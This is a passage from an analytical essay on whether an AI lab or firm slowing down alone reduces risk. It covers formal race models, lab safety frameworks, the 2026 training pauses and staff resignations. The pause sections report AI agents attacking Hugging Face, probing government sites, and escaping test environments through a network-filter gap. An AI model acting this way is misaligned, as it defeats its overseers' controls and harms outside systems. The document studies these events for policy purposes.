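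Moonshot then tested the effect of the removal using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3 percent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. AISI found the released version comparable to Mythos 5 even after the removal.

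A rival model reduced the effect further. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, where an uncut K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5 percent. If no other open model did better, Moonshot's cut lowered the best score available to attackers by 4.8 points, about half of the 9.5 points it took off K3.1 Pro's own score. The 4.8-point reduction will last only until someone publishes a better model or a skilled user trains K3.1 Pro on the missing material.

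Moonshot's stated principle that open weights should not push the limits of cyber capability could matter more than the cuts. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to this rule, a closed developer that delays a public release also delays Moonshot. But the rule binds only Moonshot, and any other open-weight developer with an equally strong model could publish first.

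### Voice cloning

OpenAI withheld another product when rivals could already match it. In March 2024 it described Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It already used the technology for ChatGPT's preset voices, but it let only a small group of partners clone new voices, citing the risk of impersonation, particularly in an election year.

The start-up ElevenLabs had sold voice cloning since early 2023, and its cheapest plan with the feature cost $5 a month. Coqui, another start-up, had published a model that anyone could download and that needed only six seconds of speech. In January 2024, two months before OpenAI's announcement, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. The lag was negative because rivals' tools were available before the announcement, so withholding Voice Engine could prevent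 only misuse that depended on it being better or easier to use than those tools.

The other sellers' safeguards were mostly weak. In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six voice cloning products. Its testers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with four of them, made by ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These companies only asked users to tick a box stating that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder, for example by asking for a specially recorded statement. OpenAI had required its partners to get the speaker's explicit consent, so k was probably above 1 for a fraudster who would otherwise have used Voice Engine. But such a fraudster had little reason to wait for OpenAI.

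A year after the announcement, Voice Engine was still in limited preview. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had moved from withholding the capability to selling custom voices to selected business customers, who had to upload a recording of the speaker giving consent. These conditions were stricter than those set by most of the companies that Consumer Reports tested.

OpenAI also meant its 2024 announcement as a warning, and urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some banks were still using them.

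## Models of one frontier lab slowing down alone

Most of the withdrawals described so far concern harm to outsiders, such as people whom police misidentify or an army watches. A frontier lab may also fear that it or a rival will lose control of a very capable system. That catastrophe would harm every lab as well as everyone else, whoever caused it. A lab therefore has a selfish reason for restraint that a seller of facial recognition lacks, but it also has one to hurry, because if it slows down it may lose its lead and the profits that come with it.

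Besides replacing lost supply, rivals may speed up to take the lead, carry on as before, or slow down because they feel less pressure. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when each response makes sense.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first formal model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and μ = e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Having five teams raises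 it to 80 percent, while halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. If the two teams know their own skill, or each other's as well, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions imply that a promise by one team could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, though they did not examine this case. Suppose one of the two teams credibly commits to full safety before anyone knows who is more skilled. The other team can then cut fewer corners and still win, so its best choice of safety level, s, rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. That team wins two thirds of the time, and the overall risk falls from 50 to 12 percent. This is most of the reduction a common rule could achieve, but it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.

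### A race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Every lab adds to the danger, whether or not it wins. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for research into more capable models. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

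The baseline numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Gan took the main ones from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the baseline, the labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

The danger from a lab's models grows with their capability and with how fast the lab improves them, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Slower progress allows more time for this research, but it also means more months spent with dangerous models. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down would only add risk.

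The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth three times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize. Arriving early helps but does not guarantee victory. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together. Each lab maximizes

e^(−H) × e^(−dT) × (B + Πp)

Here H is the total hazard over the race (in earlier sections it meant harm), so e^(−H) is the probability that no catastrophe happens. The lab finishes after T months and discounts the future by d = 0.25 percent a month. It keeps B if there is no catastrophe and has probability p of also winning the prize Π.

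Let V be the amount by which H falls if all three labs take one month longer. If only one lab takes the extra month, H falls by V/3, because each lab accounts for a third of the hazard. Discounting lowers that lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. The lab would therefore slow down alone only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means V must be at least 8.25 percent.

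For N labs, the condition is

V ≥ Nd + q(N − 1)z

where q is the sensitivity of the contest to a month's lead (0.075 in the baseline) and z is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (one half). Under a common rule, nobody loses ground by slowing down, so the condition is just V ≥ d. A lab acting alone therefore needs 33 times as much safety from each month of delay as a common rule does.

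The common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff cuts research to 0.06 percent of computing power, stretches the race to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. Gan chose q so that racing labs would settle on 50 percent, so the model shows how strong competition must be to explain such a race but isn't evidence that competition is that strong.

### When one of the three slows down

Gan then fixes one lab's research at a lower level and lets the other two choose their best response. Before any lab slows down, all three have a research level of 50 percent and the risk is 75 percent.

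| Research share of the lab that slows | Research share of each rival | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three adopt the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, the single lab achieves 27 to 30 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. Most of that comes from the lab's own slowdown. If one lab cut its research to 0.06 percent and its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 61 percent. The rivals' response lowers it by only another 4 points, to 57 percent.

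The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With one lab nearly out of the contest, each of the others has almost an even chance of winning, so a catastrophe would cost it more. But a month's lead also shifts the odds more in an even contest, which is a reason to speed up. For a small slowdown by one lab, rivals speed up if

Π/B < N(N − 2)

and slow down if the prize is larger than that. With three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the baseline value, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. With two labs the threshold is zero and the rival always slows. With four it is 8, so rivals that have room to speed up would do so unless the prize is very large. Faster rivals are the closest thing in this model to replacement in an ordinary market.

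The restrained lab would also be tempted to speed up again. At 0.06 percent, doing so could raise its expected payoff even if every other lab had also promised to slow down. A voluntary agreement that lets each lab choose its own speed, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not change that incentive.

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers that risk to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of the earlier 69. There is no published figure for one lab acting alone in this case, but if it adopted the common rule's share and its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the risk would fall to about 19 percent. A racing lab needs a V of 1.7 percent to slow down, about seven times the V needed for a common rule.

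If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of q makes labs choose 50 percent. They would do more research than that even without a prize for speed, because they discount the future and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed race. Someone who shares those estimates cannot simply scale down the numbers in the table.

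### What the three-lab model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that it does not let the labs differ in how careful they are. All three spend the same share on safety and add the same hazard at a given speed, so the harm ratio k is 1. Labs that defend staying at the frontier often argue that a less careful rival would otherwise lead. If the lab that slowed had been producing half as much hazard as each rival, it would have accounted for a fifth of the total. If the rivals did not respond, its near-exit would then lower the risk from 75 percent to about 67 percent, instead of to 61 percent.

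Each lab also chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so it cannot slow down for six months, watch what its rivals do and then decide whether to continue. Real restraint would probably be more conditional, which could set the lab back less and be more persuasive to others.

Labs in the baseline model don't learn from one another either. Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes all its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research raises the hazard for the whole industry, so the labs choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

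The model's payoff leaves out income from customers. A lab that slows research has more computing power to serve customers, but it may later lose them to companies with better AI. The model also leaves out most of the indirect effects considered earlier, including new laws, staff leaving a lab and other companies copying its example for reasons besides profit. These effects could easily matter more than the 4 points that come from rivals' strategic response.

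### A leading country that pauses alone

Acting alone looks much more effective in a companion paper. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same technology and similar baseline numbers to two countries, one of which is six months ahead. If both race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, it falls to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent if both do.

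The leader can stop for twice as long as its lead because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down as it catches up. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, a stopped leader stays ahead for

ln(1 + u)/δ months

δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of that learning to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. With δ = 0.13 and u = 3.9, the follower catches up 12 months after the leader stops.

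A single lab may have much less time to pause. By the same formula, a lab one month ahead of an otherwise identical follower could pause for only about 1.1 months. The leading American labs may be closer to a one-month lead than to the six-month lead, since Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview lasted a few weeks at most.

Several assumptions explain why a lone pause works so well for the leading country:

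- **Most of the danger comes from the leader.** In the full-speed race, its models account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. Each lab in the three-lab race accounts for only a third of the hazard.
- **The pause pays for safety research.** The leader moves the computing power it frees into safety. If it gives all its computing power to customers for 12 months instead, the risk is 71 percent.
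- **The first country to finish ends the danger.** It might do so by using its AI to defend against the other country's. If the follower's development instead continues to be dangerous, the leader's pause only lowers the risk from 99 to 94 percent.
- **The follower does not react.** It keeps racing on a fixed path, whereas rival labs in the other model choose a new speed.

The 12-month pause also uses up the whole lead. The leader then restarts with more computing power than before and finishes first, but any further delay would let the follower overtake it. A mutual pause can last longer, reducing the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36 months, provided that both countries comply and the first to finish ends the danger.

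The timing of a slowdown can matter even more than its length. Gan tests a monthly limit on risk that makes the leader slow down late in the race, when its models are most dangerous. The leader's own risk falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the follower catches up while both countries have very capable models, and global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent. The follower's contribution to global risk grows from 13 to 47 percentage points.

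### Firms that watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. It assumes that safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means that both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

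A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own models improve and shrink at rate β as its rival's models improve. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If its rival races regardless, a firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α when it races too instead of falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the growing danger does.

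If the effective hazard is below the lower threshold, firms cannot sustain pacing from an even start at the safety limit. If it is above the higher threshold, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, because a leader would gain by holding back for a while even against a rival that never slowed down. Between the two thresholds, either pacing or constant racing can persist. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race.

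With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead at the start. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start, so the failed attempt lowers its earnings by only 1.5 percent. A firm that thought its rival might slow down in response could reasonably take that chance.

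Secrecy makes this kind of cooperation harder. If a firm can race for L months before its rival notices, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L. With g = 0.5, six months of hidden work gives it a lead worth three months at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can keep pacing only if rivals detect racing quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the labs could speed up detection by reporting on models before release.

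*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is permanent. Once the danger is high enough, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too, because continuing alone would no longer be worth the risk. But both may continue until disaster strikes if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each strongly suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that expects to find out quickly when its rival stops may wait for the rival to stop first.

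These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk. But in their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond afterwards, so learning that a rival is close behind only encourages a team to take more risk. When firms can respond, seeing that a rival has slowed down gives them a reason to do the same.

### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even a likely winner should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. The paper mostly discusses nations, but much of its argument applies to companies. It begins with payoffs that supporters of racing might accept. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each side does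 better by racing, whatever the other does.

They think 2 is too high for a race between both sides and lower it to 1. One reason is that solving the technical problem of making AI follow human intentions would not prevent deliberate misuse, a preventive war or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Another is that safety research needs time and the ability to stop. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if the developer cannot risk halting, and doubling the speed of the race halves the time to learn from each generation of models.

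Even with the lower payoff, racing is still better if the other side's decision is fixed, because 1 is more than 0. The argument against racing therefore depends on influencing the other side through cooperation or deterrence. If a rival has a 90 percent chance of racing when you race, holding back is better only if it cuts that chance below 27 percent under the original payoffs, or below 57 percent under the revised ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the ranking of the payoffs to be taken seriously, and they are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain its opponent will.

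They also doubt that the winner would gain lasting control over everyone else. A rival a few months behind might steal the leading model, train its own model on the leading model's answers or sabotage the leader's data centres. The size of the winner's advantage matters in the model of competing states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause rational in more cases.

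The size of the prize also matters a great deal in the three-lab race. Gan finds that if the prize falls from a half to a quarter of what the labs have at stake, and nothing else changes, all three labs cut research from 50 to about 8 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. This is a larger drop in risk than one lab achieves by stopping almost completely.

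## What frontier labs have pledged and done about acting alone

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026, for a reason similar to the one Brad Smith gave in 2020 for staying in the facial recognition market.

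Anthropic argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

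Anthropic claims that a lone pause could make the world less safe, which is much stronger than saying it would achieve little. Suppose three labs each account for a third of the danger and one of them stops. The other two would each have to become 50 percent more dangerous to restore the original total. If the lab that stopped had been half as dangerous as each of the others, an increase of 25 percent would be enough. In Gan's three-lab model, rivals slowed down slightly instead. Anthropic's argument therefore depends mostly on the safety research and influence it would lose, which outsiders can hardly measure.

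### What the current frameworks promise

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will match their safeguards and delay if it has to.

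Neither promise covers the case Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy, in which a competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The second promise also lapses if even one competitor is careless.

Both promises apply only at a very high level of capability. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test depends on the overall pace. If other factors are slowing progress and AI only keeps the pace steady, the test is not met, even if AI is contributing a great deal.

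In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements, OpenAI said it would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework.

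The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. In it, the company describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

The reasoning behind these clauses works better for misuse than for loss of control. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only one model that will help, so if a rival already offers one, a second model with equally weak safeguards adds little harm. But each careless developer adds another chance that a developer loses control of its own system. These risks add up, like the thefts of Glover's bandits, even if each lab could truthfully call its own share small. OpenAI's condition about overall risk guards against this only if OpenAI counts its share honestly.

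### What the critics answered

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, saw the change at Anthropic as a question of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the company abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

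People also disagree about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. One participant in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* conceded that an earlier explanation of such commitments focused on government policy and mentioned escape clauses. But the explanation also said that developers would delay "if needed," and the participant thought it would be odd if this meant only when everyone else delayed too. Under an escape clause in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

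In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, one team's promise of full safety greatly reduces the risk because the other team can rely on it. Rivals cannot rely in the same way on a promise that a company can rewrite when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic's board can approve changes to the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and rivals have no say.

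The original policy had a large indirect effect. GovAI, a research organization, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and such frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is stronger evidence of imitation than any from facial recognition. But few of the companies that copied the method for assessing risk also copied an unconditional promise to stop. After Anthropic dropped its promise, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators stepped in.

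### OpenAI's pauses

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also promises to halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused work several times in 2026. In July it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. The same month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the start-up Hugging Face.

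On August 18 OpenAI announced a longer interruption. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned run remained on hold while it experimented at smaller scale. On August 7 it had concluded that Astra, its next model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

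The next halt followed an incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to be retrieving information found a gap in its test environment's network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it did not resume until October 1. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one.

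On September 28, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but its developer's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

None of these pauses took a product away from customers, so rivals had nothing to replace. The pauses were also in OpenAI's own interest. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces lawsuits and angry governments, so it has good reason to stop and repair its controls whatever its rivals do. The pauses show that a lab can stop for a few weeks after an accident, but they are weak evidence that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet hurt it.

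OpenAI's new safeguards may slow its work more than the pauses did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, safety teams must now halt a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work needs. The same chips can therefore do about a sixth less of that work, a loss of two months' worth over a year. The August and September halts together lasted less than four weeks.

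### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI did not visibly lose customers. ChatGPT and its API stayed available during the September halt. Earlier that month, the company had too much demand and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, two weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, the first at about the time OpenAI resumed training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis nevertheless ranked the newest, Gemini 4 Neon, behind both Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If the pauses set back OpenAI's capabilities, the setback was too small to push the company out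 of the leading group within two months.

This comparison can't show where OpenAI would have been without the pauses, which might have been clearly ahead. The delay to its largest training run could also have effects that appear only in later models. Its closest rival, Anthropic, was not working at full speed either. In July and August, Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems from security tests run by outside partners. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported.

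Anthropic was responding to its own accidents, and at first it did not follow OpenAI's example. In August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two companies might end up on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. By September 11, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

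At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing release is narrower than pausing training. It keeps a new model away from attackers, but the company can still use that model to build the next one, so the pause does little about a danger that critics had already raised. In mid-November, after Anthropic said it had activated part of its scaling policy, the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

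### The case for a rule that binds everyone

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI research. A slower pace would affect the signers themselves, and their request makes sense if their employers cannot safely slow down alone.

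Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. He then outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors without people), and a controlled pace across the frontier. The law would let the government block risky training, and might require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

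Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His own proposals carry a smaller version of that risk. If foreign developers were four months behind and kept up their speed, two 60-day waits would use up the lead. Foreign developers might slow down too, since they learn a good deal from the leader's models, but nobody knows by how much. This is why Amodei also wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

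David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The objection has some force. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion but half of revenue for one with $100 million. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a law could do that by exempting developers below a threshold.

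The waiting period is harder to explain as capture, because it mostly binds whoever has the strongest model and gives followers time to catch up. But the leading labs could still gain as a group, because if they all slow down, each saves money on the race without losing its place. Gan points out that the common rule in the three-lab model is the best one for the labs, and that the calculation leaves out their customers' interests and the losses a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else. The labs' support therefore doesn't show whether a particular rule is good or bad for the public. The details of the waiting period and the threshold will matter more than who asked for them.

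### What the White House Accord covers

On September 29, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of safety controls, with internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary but leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

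The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop their models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The omission was deliberate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump had told reporters a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China.

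Audits can still reduce risk if they make companies put more effort into safety. In Gan's baseline model, raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. If the labs also coordinated their speed, the probability would fall to about 4 percent. The accord does not call for anything as specific as a fivefold increase in safety research, so its effect would presumably be smaller.

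The accord might also make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because its auditors could warn early that labs are racing, as Fudenberg and Koh want outside evaluators to do. But none of the six signatories is a Chinese developer, and an open-weight lab outside the accord could offer whatever the signatories held back.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

A researcher who objects to a lab's conduct must choose whether to stay or leave, as a vendor must when it objects to a buyer's conduct. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The usual reply is the one George's colleague makes in Williams's example, that somebody less scrupulous will take the job.

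The strength of that reply depends on the researcher's job. Suppose a capabilities researcher adds 10 units of risk, and the lab has an 80 percent chance of finding a replacement who would add 12. The expected risk after the researcher leaves is 9.6 units, so leaving helps slightly. Now suppose a safety researcher removes 10 units of risk, and the lab has the same chance of finding a replacement who would remove only 6. If the safety researcher leaves, the expected reduction in risk falls from 10 units to 4.8. The replacement reply is therefore much stronger for the safety researchers Bengio was addressing than for capabilities researchers.

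One argument for leaving anyway is that the safety researcher doesn't remove much risk. The lab may ignore the research, or use the researcher's reputation to reassure politicians and recruit others. The work may also speed up development, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. If staying does more harm than good, the calculation for the capabilities researcher applies instead.

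Employees who leave can also put pressure on a company from outside. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. Siddiqui reports that Altman's talk of a coordinated pause came after resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. It also came after disclosures about agents escaping their test environments, which might have prompted it by themselves.

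More direct evidence supports staying. According to Beaumont, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns. Outsiders could not have tested that model before its release. Staff also see information that the public does not. Anthropic must share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, although until July 2026 it had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. The 1,100 people who signed the July letter got attention partly because they still worked in the industry.

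Amodei describes a third option, moving to a more careful lab. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei benefits from this advice, and his evidence is anecdotal. But it fits Hirschman's point that complaints have more influence when the person complaining can leave. It also suggests that a researcher who leaves without explaining why loses most of the benefit of leaving.

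Mass departures would probably have more effect than the same number of departures spread over several years, because a lab can replace one specialist far more easily than a whole team. But they may also leave the remaining staff too weak to win the next dispute, as Google's employees were in 2026.

Staff influence may not last. A lab that depends on a few hundred researchers has to listen when many of them threaten to leave. Anthropic defines a highly capable model partly as one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers. A lab with such a model could lose most of its researchers and hardly slow down.
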